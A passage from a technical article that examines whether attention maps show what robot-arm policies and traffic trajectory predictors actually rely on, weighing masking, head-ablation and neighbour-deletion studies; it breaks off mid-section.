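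Removing an attention sink corrects the false impression that the robot's action depended on an empty corner of the picture. It provides much less evidence about whether the action depended on the regions that light up instead.

In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the object received no more attention after the cleaning than before. It became the brightest region because the sinks, which had received more attention, were removed. Suppose a sink gets 60 units of attention, a mug's handle gets 4 and every other patch gets 1. If the software scales the map to its largest value, the handle appears at 7% of full brightness. Removing the sink raises the handle to 100%, although it still gets 4 units. The cleaned map correctly shows that the handle gets more attention than the other patches, but an engineer could easily conclude that the model relies on it heavily.

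Zhang and colleagues also tried forcing the freed attention onto the image instead of letting it return to the text sink. This raised attention on the object by up to 2.6 times but didn't change accuracy, so even much more attention to the right object need not improve the answers.

Cleaned maps are better for finding objects. In another experiment, software cropped the photograph around the brightest region of the map and gave the model an enlarged version before it finished answering. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the crop missed the object 78% of the time using the original map and 10% using the cleaned one. Across the seven models tested with both kinds of map, the crops raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points with the original maps and 4.1 with the cleaned ones. But the crops helped most when the photograph was too large for the model to process in full detail. In those cases the map marked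 the right place even though the model lacked a clear view of the object, so a bright object on the map doesn't mean that the model made good use of it.

The BEHAVIOR team's cleaned maps follow the objects and the grippers, so they are plausible, but the team did not report a masking test to check whether the maps are faithful.

A bright spot on an empty surface isn't necessarily a sink. A policy that replays a path to a mug's usual place might attend to that part of the table even when the mug is gone, and the spot could stay bright across episodes, as a sink does. Covering that part of the table with a cloth would help tell the two apart. If the spot is a sink like those in the BEHAVIOR policy, it should stay bright and the arm should move as before. If the policy uses the table's appearance to find its way, the arm will probably move differently.

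## Does attention show which parts of the scene drive a robot arm?

Papers that present a new robot policy often include a few frames in which the policy's attention falls on the object the robot is about to pick up. They usually claim the policy is "grounded", meaning it connects its instruction and actions to the right things in the scene. Even with every attention sink removed, such frames show only where attention went. A few research groups have gone further by covering parts of the scene, dropping image tokens or switching off attention heads, then counting how often the arm still succeeded.

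### A few good frames

*WorldGuide*, which claims immunity to distractors, is one example of the usual practice. Another is *AimBot* (2025), which draws aiming lines and crosshairs on the camera images and illustrates their effect with a map from a single head, head 11 of layer 1. An early layer has the advantage that the patch tokens have hardly mixed yet, but the rest of the network may not use that head's output.

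Choosing one head also weakens the evidence because there are so many to choose from. Zero-WAM is a world-action model, which generates a video of what will happen next along with the robot's actions. It has 30 layers with 24 video heads each, so an engineer can draw 720 maps for the same moment. *Targeted Adaptation of World-Action Models via Interaction and Motion Heads* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows two maps from the same layer as the gripper approaches an object. One focuses sharply on the object and the other spreads across the whole scene. Each accurately shows one head, but a reader who saw only the first would get a very different impression of the model.

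Suppose the object covers 5% of the patches and each head's brightest patch falls at random. In any one frame, about 36 of the 720 heads would have their brightest patch on the object. The expected number that would do so in all of three unrelated frames is 720 × 0.05³, or about 0.09, so a head that does is fairly good evidence of attention that follows the object. This holds only if the frames were chosen without looking at the attention maps. In a recording of 200 frames, a head whose brightest patch falls at random would still land on the object in about 10, and a figure could show only those frames.

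Averaging over all heads avoids having to choose one, but it has the drawbacks described earlier. Developers could also choose the head and the frames before looking at any maps, and include maps from failed attempts. A map that keeps highlighting the mug while the gripper closes on empty air is at least as informative as one from a successful grasp.

### Measuring the overlap

*VLA-Trace* uses averages over whole episodes instead of a handful of frames. It tested two VLA policies, π0.5 and OpenVLA, on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks, most with two steps, such as turning on a stove and putting a pot on it. OpenVLA is built on the language model Llama and produces actions one token at a time.

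The simulator knows which pixels belong to the gripper, the rest of the arm and the objects the task involves. At each step, the researchers compared the action tokens' average attention map with each region in three ways. Two are the scores already described for object masks: the share of attention inside the region, and peak hits, which work like the pointing game. The third is the overlap between the region and the brightest patches:

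overlap = patches in both the region and the brightest 10% / patches in either

The overlap depends heavily on the region's size. In an image of 256 patches, the brightest 10% are 26 patches. If an object covers 12 patches and 8 of them are among the brightest, the overlap is 8/(26 + 12 − 8), or 0.27. Even if all 12 were among the brightest, the overlap would be only 12/26, or 0.46. The share favours large regions.

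The brightest patch was on the robot or a relevant object 96% of the time for OpenVLA and 63% of the time for π0.5. A few well-chosen frames would hide how often π0.5's brightest patch was somewhere else. Attention also followed the order of the task. In the stove example, it was mainly on the stove in the first half of the episode and on the pot in the second.

### Covering parts of the scene

*VLA-Trace* tested which regions the policies need by covering regions in every camera image while the robot worked. It covered them with the background colour, solid black, or a coarse mosaic. The background colour hides a region most thoroughly because the other two leave its outline visible.

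The experiment included two further policies. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements instead of action tokens, and X-VLA is a smaller model with a different design. These are the average losses for the first three policies, in percentage points, over four groups of LIBERO tasks:

| What the researchers covered | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target object | 76.5 | 47.8 | 60.3 |
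| Gripper | 52.9 | 52.3 | 3.1 |
| Arm without gripper | 7.0 | 46.5 | 5.0 |
| Whole robot | 56.3 | 69.4 | 18.4 |
| Background (black) | 25.3 | 30.0 | 27.1 |
| Background (mosaic) | 7.8 | 2.8 | 4.9 |

Covering the gripper ruined the performance of π0.5 and OpenVLA but hardly affected OpenVLA-OFT, probably because OpenVLA-OFT also receives the robot's joint state as numbers, while the other two had to locate the gripper visually in this experiment. An attention map that highlighted the gripper would therefore be misleading for OpenVLA-OFT.

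π0.5 lost only 6.7 points when the gripper was covered in black, but 52.9 when it was covered in the background colour. The policy apparently needs the gripper's location but not its surface details. An attention map can't separate the two, because both kinds of information come from the same patches.

The covers themselves probably cause some of the losses. When the task was to pick up one object and put it in a basket, OpenVLA succeeded 70% of the time with the original images, 72% with the gripper blacked out and only 4% with a mosaic over the gripper. The mosaic keeps more of the picture than the black patch does, so missing information can't easily explain the drop. The policy may have responded to the pattern as if it were something else. The background figures need the same caution, because a real kitchen is never completely black.

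Most surprisingly, X-VLA succeeded on the same basket tasks 98.6% of the time normally and 94.2% with the target object painted out. It may have used traces such as the object's shadow, or it may have moved to the place where the object usually stands, as *Not All Features Are Created Equal* suspected of other policies. Moving the hidden object would distinguish the two explanations. An engineer could learn little about why this arm succeeds from an attention map centred on the object, because the map would highlight the same place whether the policy recognises the object or only its usual location.

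### Where the two rankings part

For π0.5 and OpenVLA, attention and covering can be compared on the same tasks. This table shows the three attention measures on LIBERO-10, along with the success rate before and after the researchers painted the region in the background colour:

| Policy and region | Share of attention | Overlap | Peak hits | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5: objects | 26% | 0.14 | 42% | 75% → 0% |
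| π0.5: gripper | 18% | 0.24 | 17% | 75% → 8% |
| π0.5: rest of arm | 19% | 0.11 | 5% | 75% → 53% |
| OpenVLA: objects | 25% | 0.15 | 36% | 54% → 5% |
| OpenVLA: gripper | 20% | 0.22 | 50% | 54% → 11% |
| OpenVLA: rest of arm | 26% | 0.11 | 33% | 54% → 10% |

π0.5 gave the gripper and the rest of the arm almost equal shares of attention, but covering the gripper cost 67 points and covering the rest of the arm cost 22. The arm's size may account for part of the mismatch. If it covers several times as many patches as the gripper, each of its patches gets much less attention. It may also be redundant, since a policy that can see the gripper can often work out where the arm must be.

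The other two measures give different rankings. By overlap, π0.5 relies most on the gripper, then the objects, then the arm. By peak hits, the order is objects, gripper, arm, which matches the result of covering the regions. This match doesn't establish that peak hits are the right measure, because with only one policy and six possible orders of the three regions, one of the three measures could easily match by luck.

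The OpenVLA results don't settle the question, because covering any of the three regions left the policy with a success rate of about 5% to 11%, which barely separates them. Measuring how much the predicted movement changes in a single frame would be more sensitive than counting successes. The two policies' attention figures also aren't strictly comparable. OpenVLA's three shares add up to 70%, but *VLA-Trace* gives 59% for all the regions together, so some patches must count towards two regions, while the shares for π0.5 add up exactly.

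A map of the action tokens' attention to the image can also miss visual information that reaches them through other tokens. In a separate experiment, the researchers blocked the action tokens from reading any image token, in every layer. The average success rate of π0.5 fell from 96.9% to 1.0%, which shows that this policy depends on the direct connection the map depicts. OpenVLA fell from 70.5% to 23.4%, and it still succeeded 44% of the time on tasks that require spatial reasoning. Its prompt tokens come after the image tokens and can read from them, so they presumably passed some of the visual information on to the action tokens.

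The connection in π0.5 is concentrated in a few layers. Blocking it around the most vulnerable layer reduced success on LIBERO-10 from 93.5% to 4%. (The same policy scored 75% on these tasks in the covering experiment, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.) *VLA-Trace* found the strongest link between image and action tokens at layer 14, close to where blocking did the most damage. *Gaze Prompts* chose layers 8 to 13 for its maps of the related policy π0. The policies and reading tokens differ, but the layers with the most sensible maps may not be the ones that most affect the movement.

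Most published maps also show only one camera's view. In π0.5, about 19% of the action tokens' attention went to the wrist camera and 9% to the camera facing the scene. An overlay on the scene camera's image makes the better illustration, but it omits about two thirds of the attention to images.

### Keeping or dropping the most attended tokens

A robot policy runs faster if it processes fewer image tokens, and many methods keep only those with the most attention, on the assumption that they matter most. In *Beyond Attention Magnitude*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on CogACT, a VLA policy that reads 256 image tokens. They ran it in SIMPLER, a simulator designed to reproduce real robot set-ups.

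The researchers compared keeping the 45 most attended tokens with skipping the highest-ranked ones and keeping 45 from further down. Those 45 came from the lower end of a larger group of highly ranked tokens, so they weren't the least attended overall.

On a task called MoveNear, in which the robot moves one object close to another, the robot succeeded 80.0% of the time with the most attended tokens and 73.8% with the lower-ranked ones. On a task with drawers, the lower-ranked tokens gave 77.3% success, better than the most attended tokens and the full set of 256, which gave 72.7%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the highest-ranked tokens can mislead a policy, and that removing them can work like removing noise.

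The drawer result is good evidence that the policy doesn't need its most attended tokens for that task. It doesn't show that the policy can do without the corresponding parts of the scene, since neighbouring tokens may still carry information about them. The researchers ranked tokens by the attention each received from all other tokens, including other patches and words, so the ranking differs from a map of what the action tokens attend to.

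They then looked for a sign that would tell an engineer when to trust attention. An obvious candidate is entropy, which measures how spread out attention is:

entropy = −(the sum over all patches of p × log₂ p)

Here p is a patch's share of the attention. Attention spread evenly over 256 patches has an entropy of 8 bits, and attention spread evenly over 4 has an entropy of 2 bits. The entropies of the reliable and unreliable cases overlapped almost completely, so the focus of the attention was little help in telling them apart.

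The stability of the ranking from one layer to the next worked much better. Liu and colleagues measured it with Kendall's tau, the rank correlation that Alvanpour and colleagues used for grasp failures. Given one reliable and one unreliable case, tau correctly distinguished them 91% of the time. Surprisingly, the unreliable cases had the more stable rankings. The researchers suspect that in these cases the policy settles on the wrong features in an early layer and keeps them through the later ones.

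This explanation is speculative, as they partly acknowledge. They also seem to have labelled cases as reliable or unreliable largely by task. If so, tau might just reflect whether the picture shows a drawer, which would separate the cases equally well but reveal nothing about attention. Comparing frames within a single task would be a stronger test.

A method that uses tau to decide how many highly attended tokens to keep raised CogACT's average success rate from 72.7% to 78.1% while keeping only 56 tokens. Keeping the 56 most attended tokens gave 74.1%. With OpenVLA in the same simulator, both methods succeeded about 28% of the time, compared with 34% for the full set of tokens. Highly attended tokens may therefore do more harm than good only for CogACT on certain tasks.

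### Switching off attention heads

Zhu and colleagues offer a better way to choose heads than picking the one with the most attractive map. They looked for heads that depend on the place where the robot will next grasp or release something, and called them "Next-Interaction Heads". For each video head in Zero-WAM, they removed the token at that place, shared its attention among the remaining tokens, and measured how much the head's output O changed:

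D = |O − O without the token|² / |O|²

Removing any token changes the output somewhat, so they repeated the measurement with four control tokens: a random token, one as far from the gripper as the target, the previous target, and the target after next. A head's score is the natural logarithm of the target's effect divided by the largest control effect. Suppose removing the target gives a D of 0.08 and removing the controls gives 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.02. The score is then log(0.08/0.04) = log 2, or about 0.69. A head that follows every relevant object equally would score about 0, even if its map looks sensible.

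The researchers also selected "Motion Heads". In these heads, attention from one video frame to the previous one matches the direction in which things moved between the two frames. They then set the outputs of the selected heads to zero and tested a fine-tuned version of Zero-WAM on six tasks it had not been trained on:

| Heads switched off | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| 24 random heads | 53.9% |
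| 24 Next-Interaction Heads | 40.6% |
| 48 random heads | 47.4% |
| 48 Motion Heads | 0.9% |

With the Next-Interaction Heads switched off, the robot often missed the object it was supposed to grasp. Switching off the Motion Heads left ghostly copies of objects in the predicted video, and the robot stalled. The selected heads matter more than random ones, although the effect varies between tasks. When the task was placing an empty cup, switching off the Next-Interaction Heads only reduced success from 91.3% to 90.3%.

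This is much stronger evidence than a few frames because both steps are interventions. Removing the target changes what the head passes on, and removing the head changes whether the robot succeeds. But the robot might depend on something else that the same heads carry. Removing the target token from these heads alone while the robot works, and checking whether it then misses the object, would settle that question.

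The same selection procedure gave mixed results in four other world-action models. Success rates after switching off random and selected heads were:

| Model | Random / Next-Interaction | Random / Motion |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 90.0% / 85.6% | 91.8% / 90.5% |
| Motus | 85.9% / 85.5% | 85.0% / 75.8% |
| OpenWAM-α | 98.6% / 91.9% | 99.4% / 98.5% |
| Cosmos3-Edge | 81.9% / 51.7% | 96.6% / 37.5% |

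In Motus, the Next-Interaction Heads made no real difference. Zhu and colleagues explain that its action tokens can also read the current image through a separate vision-language branch, so they don't need the video heads to find the target. The heads follow the next target closely, and their maps would look convincing in a paper, but the robot hardly needs them.

The comparison with random heads may also exaggerate the differences slightly. The researchers drew the random heads for these four models from all layers, but the selected heads were mostly in the middle layers in the models whose layout they show. If the middle layers matter more in general, some of the effect comes from the layer and not from what the heads attend to. Random heads from the same layers as the selected ones would be a fairer control.

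### Attention and robustness

The best evidence for attention maps comes from comparing many policies. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Attentive Feature Aggregation*, trained policies on top of 14 existing image encoders, which they left unchanged. Each policy learned ten simulated tasks, with 25 demonstrations per task. The researchers then changed the lighting or the table's texture and measured how often the robot still succeeded.

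For the seven encoders that were vision transformers, the share of attention that fell on the robot's arm and the objects it handled had a correlation of 0.81 with success in the changed scenes. The entropy of the attention had a correlation of −0.87 with success, so policies with more focused attention coped better with the changes.

Attentive Feature Aggregation (AFA) adds a small attention layer between the encoder and the policy. The layer has a single query, learned from the demonstrations along with the rest of the policy, and it passes the policy a weighted mixture of the encoder's tokens. It learned to put more attention on the arm and the objects without direct supervision of where to attend. Average success in familiar scenes rose only from 63.1% to 66.4%, but in changed scenes it tripled for some encoders.

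The method also worked on real robots. One arm had to put a small box into a tin. With unfamiliar objects lying around, it succeeded 17.5% of the time without the extra layer and 75% with it, though the two versions did about equally well on a clear table. In a smaller test, with 16 trials in total, another arm had to push an object, and the extra layer raised its success rate in changed scenes from 0% to 100%.

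Attention maps from this extra layer deserve more trust than most, because all the image information the policy receives passes through that layer, whereas in a VLA policy it can take many other routes. A token with almost no weight in the extra layer contributes almost nothing to the policy's input. However, the encoder has already mixed information between patches, so a token's weight doesn't apply only to its own patch.

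*Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) links diffuse attention maps to a loss of grounding when developers fine-tune a vision-language model to output actions. *VLA-Trace* reports that attention became more focused on the robot and objects after fine-tuning on the test tasks, but its policies had already been trained on robot data before that fine-tuning. In its π0.5 example, the policy failed before fine-tuning and succeeded afterwards, so the sharper map coincided with better performance.

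Zhu and colleagues raised Zero-WAM's success on unfamiliar tasks from 45.0% to 56.2% by fine-tuning only its Next-Interaction Heads. Fine-tuning the same number of random heads gave 52.2%, so most of the gain came from additional training and about four points from the choice of heads. When they also trained the action heads that read from the Motion Heads, success reached 62.3%, compared with 57.3% for an equal number of random heads and 57.9% for fine-tuning the whole model. These results suggest that the selection identifies useful parts of the network, but they don't test whether any particular map explains a movement.

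### Why a correlation across policies doesn't validate one map

A correlation of 0.81 across policies may help an engineer choose an encoder, but it is little help in judging whether a particular map explains what her robot just did. Suppose three policies put 20%, 40% and 60% of their attention on the arm and objects, and succeed in 10%, 50% and 90% of trials. The correlation across the policies is perfect. Within the third policy, however, the share could average 59% in successful trials and 69% in failed ones, and still average 60% overall. An engineer who took high attention on the object as a sign that a particular grasp would succeed would then be wrong more often than if she had ignored it.

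The correlation doesn't show that attention causes success, and neither does the Grad-CAM overlap in *Robots Pre-train Robots*. In the study by Tsagkas and colleagues, the extra layer changed both the attention and the information that reached the policy. Comparing policies with and without the layer therefore shows that it helps, but can't separate the effect of attending to the right place from the layer's other effects. The correlation also rests on only 14 points, from seven encoders with and without the layer. If the layer raises both quantities, it can strengthen the correlation even when the pattern across the encoders alone is weaker.

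The researchers also took the maps from expert demonstrations but the success rates from the policies' own attempts in changed scenes, so the maps don't show what a policy attended to when it failed. Entropy also doesn't measure where attention falls, so a map concentrated on a single patch of wall has the lowest possible entropy. Liu and colleagues found entropy useless for telling reliable frames from unreliable ones within one policy.

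To validate attention maps for one policy, an engineer could record a few hundred attempts and check whether attention on the object predicts which attempts fail. She could then cover bright regions and equally large dim ones, as in the test suggested earlier for Grad-CAM, and compare how much the arm's next movement changes. If covering the bright regions consistently changes it more, the maps are useful for that policy on those tasks. She would have to repeat the test after fine-tuning the policy or adding an input such as the joint state, since either can change what the arm depends on.

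## Does attention identify the road users that matter to a trajectory predictor?

Attention is easier to test in a trajectory predictor than in a robot arm. Other software locates the cars, people and lanes before the predictor runs, so a token can stand for a whole car instead of a patch of pixels. An engineer can delete that car from the input without leaving a grey square in an image, then check whether the predicted path changes. Several research groups have run such tests since 2021, but none compared the results with the predictor's attention weights.

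### From a traffic scene to tokens

*ProphNet* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2023) describes a predictor that forecasts the path of one road user, the target. The software first shifts and rotates the scene so that the target sits at the origin and faces along the x-axis. A small network turns the target's recent positions, velocities and headings into one token. Each neighbouring road user gets a token computed from its motion relative to the target. Each lane centreline or boundary, stored as a chain of short straight segments, also gets a token. Three attention layers then mix the tokens. An attention map colours each neighbour and lane by the weight it receives from the target's token.

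*AgentFormer* (Yuan, Weng and colleagues, 2021) uses a separate token for each road user at each moment. Its pedestrian data has eight observed moments over 3.2 seconds, so ten people produce 80 tokens, and an attention map can show which neighbour received attention and when. The model uses one set of queries and keys for tokens that belong to the same person and another for tokens of different people. It attaches features of the road map to the road users' tokens instead of giving lanes their own, so its attention maps can't show whether a lane mattered.

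Both papers present their maps as signs of sensible reasoning. In AgentFormer's maps, most attention goes to the target's own path and to recent moments, and nearby neighbours get more than distant ones. In one example, the map highlights the moment when an adjacent pedestrian turned. ProphNet's map of a car at a junction gives more weight to vehicles ahead and to the side than to those behind, which Wang and colleagues call "reasonably alike how humans attend to different traffic elements". This comparison is based on a single figure and concerns whether the map looks plausible. Neither paper tests whether deleting a highlighted neighbour changes the prediction.

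ProphNet's design also limits what its map can explain. The model first drafts 12 rough paths using only the target's own motion, then adds information about likely destinations from its attention layers. The map covers only this added information. Predictions from the drafts alone ended 9.06 metres from the true endpoint on average, compared with 5.33 metres for the full model, so the rest of the scene clearly matters. But the full model adds neighbours and lanes together, and the lanes could account for most of the improvement.

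### How researchers score a prediction

The average displacement error (ADE) is the average distance between the predicted and actual positions over the forecast. The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the end. If a forecast has three time steps and the prediction is off by 1, 2 and 3 metres, its ADE is 2 metres and its FDE is 3 metres. Since most predictors output several paths, researchers usually report minADE, the lowest ADE among those paths.

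This makes minADE blind to the probabilities. A predictor that gives the correct left turn a probability of 1% gets the same minADE as one that gives the same path 90%. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) fills this gap:

NLL = −log(probability that the model gave to the actual path)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, so lower is better. Real predictors assign a probability density over positions, which can exceed 1, so the NLL can be negative.

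The choice of score affects which neighbours look important. If a cyclist makes the model shift probability from "straight on" to "left" without changing either predicted path, deleting the cyclist changes the NLL but not the minADE.

### Three meanings of "important"

A neighbour can matter because it changes the prediction, because it makes the prediction more accurate, or because it influenced the real driver. These come apart easily. Suppose the target is a car approaching a junction:

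| Neighbour | Changes the prediction | Improves its accuracy | Influenced the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead that brakes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Car on the side road that stops because its light is red | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cars in a distant car park | Yes | No | No |
| Pedestrian at the kerb whom the model ignores | No | No | Yes |

The car on the side road is a useful clue that the target has a green light, although the target's driver was watching the light, not that car. The parked cars might affect the prediction only because similar cars happened to be present during right turns in the training data.

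Attention comes closest to showing which neighbouring road users change the prediction, but it is an uncertain guide even to that, for the same reasons as with robot arms. It can't show which neighbours improve accuracy, because attention weights are never negative, so a neighbour that makes the prediction worse looks the same as one that makes it better. An attention map also describes only the model's calculation, and the driver may have responded to something else.

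### Predictors that ignored their neighbours

In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) measured which inputs improved accuracy by computing Shapley values for the prediction error instead of the prediction. They removed a neighbour by cutting its connection to the target inside the model, and they replaced the target's own past with that of a stationary person or vehicle.

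Because neighbours differ from scene to scene, the researchers took the score of the most helpful neighbour in each scene and averaged those scores over the dataset. They also added a dummy, a road user copied from another time or scene. A dummy can't have influenced the target, so real neighbours should help a model that has learned interactions much more than dummies do.

On two collections of pedestrian and campus recordings and on nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, the target's own past contributed the most by far. The most helpful neighbour contributed almost nothing, and a dummy contributed about the same. The researchers also removed all the neighbours at once. These are the minADE values for Trajectron++, a widely used predictor of the time (only numbers in the same row are comparable):

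| Dataset | With neighbours | Without neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| ETH-UCY (pedestrians) | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Stanford Drone Dataset (campus) | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| nuScenes (driving) | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| SportVU (basketball) | 4.86 | 6.62 |

Results differed on basketball data because players constantly react to each other. In one counter-attack, the other main players and the ball contributed more to the prediction than the target's own past, and real players generally contributed clearly more than dummies. A version of Trajectron++ with a separate connection to each neighbour depended even more on the neighbours, and its error rose from 4.78 to 7.49 without neighbour information. The models could therefore learn interactions, but the popular datasets did little to encourage this.

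An unchanged error after removing everybody doesn't by itself prove that the model ignored them. Suppose four neighbours have these Shapley effects on the error, in metres:

−0.40 − 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.25 = −0.05

The neighbours' effects add up to the difference between the error with all four neighbours and the error with none. If the error is 1.00 metre with none, it is 0.95 metres with all four, because large individual effects nearly cancel out. The first neighbour cuts the error by 0.40 metres and the second by 0.10, while the last two add 0.45 between them. If the effects simply add up, keeping only the first two would lower the error to 0.50 metres.

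Makansi and colleagues largely avoided this problem by scoring the most helpful neighbour in each scene. The example would score 0.40 by this method, so their near-zero scores suggest that the older models got hardly any help from neighbours on these datasets. But the method can't detect harmful neighbours. They also warn that a low score may mean the model failed to learn a real influence, so it isn't evidence that people ignore each other when they walk or drive.

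### Asking people who mattered

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) tried to identify which road users influenced the driver. They used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic scenes, and made the recording vehicle the target. Five people watched each 20-second scene and marked every road user whose presence would affect a human driver in any way, including any they were unsure about. A road user counted as "causal" if at least one of the five marked it.

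On average, only 13% of the road users in a scene were causal. These were an average of 28 metres from the vehicle, compared with 49 metres for all road users. An attention map that favoured nearby road users would therefore partly overlap with these labels, even if the model had learned nothing about who influences whom.

The labels are opinions about what a driver would do. Of the road users labelled causal, 24% were marked by only one of the five labellers. In a queue of cars, the labellers had to mark only the car directly in front. They watched 20 seconds of driving, while each example given to a predictor covers about 9 seconds, so some of the marked road users may have mattered only before or after it.

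The researchers then deleted all the non-causal road users. If the labels are right, the vehicle would have driven the same way without them, so the prediction should stay the same. These are the results for three predictors trained only on the recording vehicle:

| Predictor | minADE before | minADE after | Average change per scene, ignoring its sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 m | 0.395 m | 0.141 m (37.5%) |
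| Scene Transformer | 0.250 m | 0.265 m | 0.067 m (26.8%) |
| Wayformer | 0.393 m | 0.406 m | 0.101 m (25.7%) |

The overall error rose by 3% to 6%, but the error in individual scenes changed by 26% to 38% of the average. The overall rise was smaller because many scenes improved, which offset much of the increase in others. For example, if the error rises by 0.16 metres in one scene and falls by 0.12 metres in another, the average error rises by 0.02 metres, although the average size of the change is 0.14 metres. With MultiPath++, the prediction improved in 43% of scenes after the deletion. Most scenes changed little, but a few changed by more than a metre.

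Roelofs and colleagues offer several explanations. The models may have learned accidental patterns, such as the number of cars in a faraway car park. They may also use parked cars to work out where the road is, since some predicted paths broke the rules of the road once the cars were removed. And a scene missing most of its road users may look unlike anything in the training data, as a picture with a grey square does. When the number of non-causal road users deleted was limited to the number of causal ones, the average change in error across all the models fell from 0.131 to 0.051 metres. Deleting the causal ones changed the error by 0.145 metres, so each causal road user had a larger effect than each non-causal one.

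That last figure needs careful interpretation because the actual path in the data doesn't change after the deletion. It still shows a vehicle reacting to people who are no longer in the scene. Even a perfect predictor's error would rise, because it would forecast what the vehicle would have done without them.

### Helpful and harmful neighbours

Newer predictors do use information about neighbouring road users, but it sometimes makes their predictions worse. In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) estimated a Shapley value for each neighbour's effect on the negative log-likelihood. They call neighbours that lowered this error (a negative value) "Super Agents" and those that raised it "Confounding Agents".

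They tested QEANet and LAformer on nuScenes, and MTR and EDA on the Waymo data, training each model five times from different random seeds. They also trained BeTop, which forecasts two interacting road users together, three times. For the insertion test, they started with an empty scene and added neighbours in order, the most helpful first. QEANet's error fell quickly as the helpful neighbours came in and then climbed again with the harmful ones, giving a U-shaped curve. These are the two ends and the low point of the curve for each model, as minADE in metres:

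| Predictor | No neighbours | Helpful neighbours only | All neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | 1.116 | 0.961 | 1.053 |
| LAformer | 1.024 | 0.882 | 0.948 |
| MTR | 0.893 | 0.695 | 0.700 |
| EDA | 0.841 | 0.667 | 0.673 |
| BeTop | 1.221 | 0.912 | 0.988 |

Jost and colleagues conclude that the helpful and harmful effects nearly cancel out. This fits the nuScenes models fairly well. With QEANet, the harmful neighbours undid 59% of the improvement in minADE and about two thirds of that in NLL. The conclusion fits MTR and EDA much less well. The harmful neighbours added only 0.005 and 0.006 metres of error, well within the variation between training runs, whereas removing all the neighbours made both models far worse.

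The results in the middle column also could not be achieved in practice, because the researchers needed the car's actual path to decide which neighbours were helpful. Some neighbours may look harmful only by chance. Suppose a neighbour makes the model raise the probability of a left turn from 50% to 60%, and cars in this situation do turn left 60% of the time. When the car turns left, the neighbour lowers the NLL by 0.18. When it goes straight on, the neighbour raises the NLL by 0.22 and counts as harmful, although the model used it correctly. On average the neighbour lowers the NLL by 0.02, but in a single recording it looks either helpful or harmful, depending on which way the car went.

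Luck can't be the whole explanation, though, because QEANet's harmful neighbours did much less damage on the scenes it had trained on than on new ones. This difference suggests that the model had memorised irrelevant details.

The comparison between training runs is stronger evidence of a problem. The researchers counted how many of five models each neighbour helped. When they ran one trained QEANet five times with different random numbers, the result for each neighbour was nearly always the same. When they compared five QEANets trained from different seeds, agreement was close to chance. If each result were a coin toss, all five would agree on only about 6% of neighbours. The actual path was the same for all five models, so an unlucky left turn can't explain their disagreement.

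The count treats all neighbours equally, however small their effect. Two models might differ on a distant car that barely affects either one's predictions but match on the car in front. Counting only neighbours with large effects would show how serious the difference is. Even so, an engineer shouldn't generalise from a map of one trained model, because even a faithful map could describe behaviour that disappears when the same network is retrained on the same data.

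Jost and colleagues also checked whether the road users that helped or harmed MTR's predictions matched the human labels from *Causal Agents*. Road users labelled causal were only slightly more likely than chance to be helpful, and many were harmful. For those labelled non-causal, the results looked random. The researchers take this to mean that the model doesn't prioritise the road users who matter.

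The paper's own deletion test suggests the opposite. Deleting all the causal road users changed MTR's error in each scene by an average of 62% of its usual value, while deleting all the non-causal ones changed it by 13%. For EDA, the figures were 73% and 17%. Part of this gap arises because the models are judged against a path that was influenced by the deleted road users. Still, the gap suggests that the causal road users have a large effect on the prediction, even if that effect is almost as likely to hurt accuracy as to help it. The models seem better at identifying which road users matter than at predicting how those road users will affect the path.

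As a remedy, the paper adds a module that penalises the model for passing on information about neighbours unless it helps the forecast. This slightly lowered the error of QEANet, MTR and EDA but raised it for LAformer and BeTop. It also made the predictions less sensitive to noise in the input. Retrained models with the module still disagreed about which road users were helpful, and no more of the causal road users were helpful than before. The researchers acknowledge that the core problem remains.

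### What deletion implies for attention maps

None of these deletion studies tested attention weights. Jost and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace's results on language models as a reason to use Shapley values instead of attention weights, but didn't check whether attention fails in the same way in their own predictors. The AgentFormer and ProphNet papers include attention maps but no deletion tests.

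The deletion results still make some readings of the maps less reliable. Attention to nearby cars matches the human labels of where causal road users tend to be, but half of those cars may be making the forecast worse. And because the older models got the same help from a dummy neighbour as from a real one, the model might treat a neighbour that is bright on the map no differently from a road user copied in from another street.

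An engineer could test directly whether attention identifies the neighbours that matter. The test would record the target's attention to each neighbour, delete the neighbours one at a time, and measure how far the predicted paths move and how their probabilities change. Comparing each new prediction with the original one, instead of with the actual path, would measure a neighbour's influence separately from the model's accuracy. ProphNet takes about 28 milliseconds to forecast 64 road users, so testing a scene with 24 neighbours would take less than a second. Deleting a neighbour also redistributes the attention it received among the others, so the engineer should repeat the test with the neighbour's value vector set to zero instead.

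### Closing the gate on irrelevant road users

Another approach is to build a model whose attention has to be selective. Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues (2024), in *Curb Your Attention*, did this with CRiTIC, a modified version of MTR. A separate network looks at the recent motion of every pair of road users and outputs a gate between 0 and 1, which estimates whether one influences the other. The model then multiplies each attention weight by its gate:

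output = sum over road users of (gate × attention weight × value)

Suppose the target's attention weights are 0.6 for a parked car, 0.3 for the car ahead and 0.1 for itself. If the parked car's gate is 0 and the others are 1, the weights become 0, 0.3 and 0.1. The missing 0.6 isn't redistributed, so closing a gate works like setting a token's value vector to zero rather than deleting the token.

During training, random noise replaces whatever a closed gate blocks, so the model gains nothing by attending to a blocked road user. A penalty keeps most gates closed, which forces the model to open them only for road users that improve the forecast. The model also learns to reconstruct hidden parts of one road user's motion from the motion of the others. The gates are trained only on recorded motion, and the human labels are used only to test them.

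The test was again to delete the non-causal road users. Ahmadi and colleagues could choose how many gates to leave open after training:

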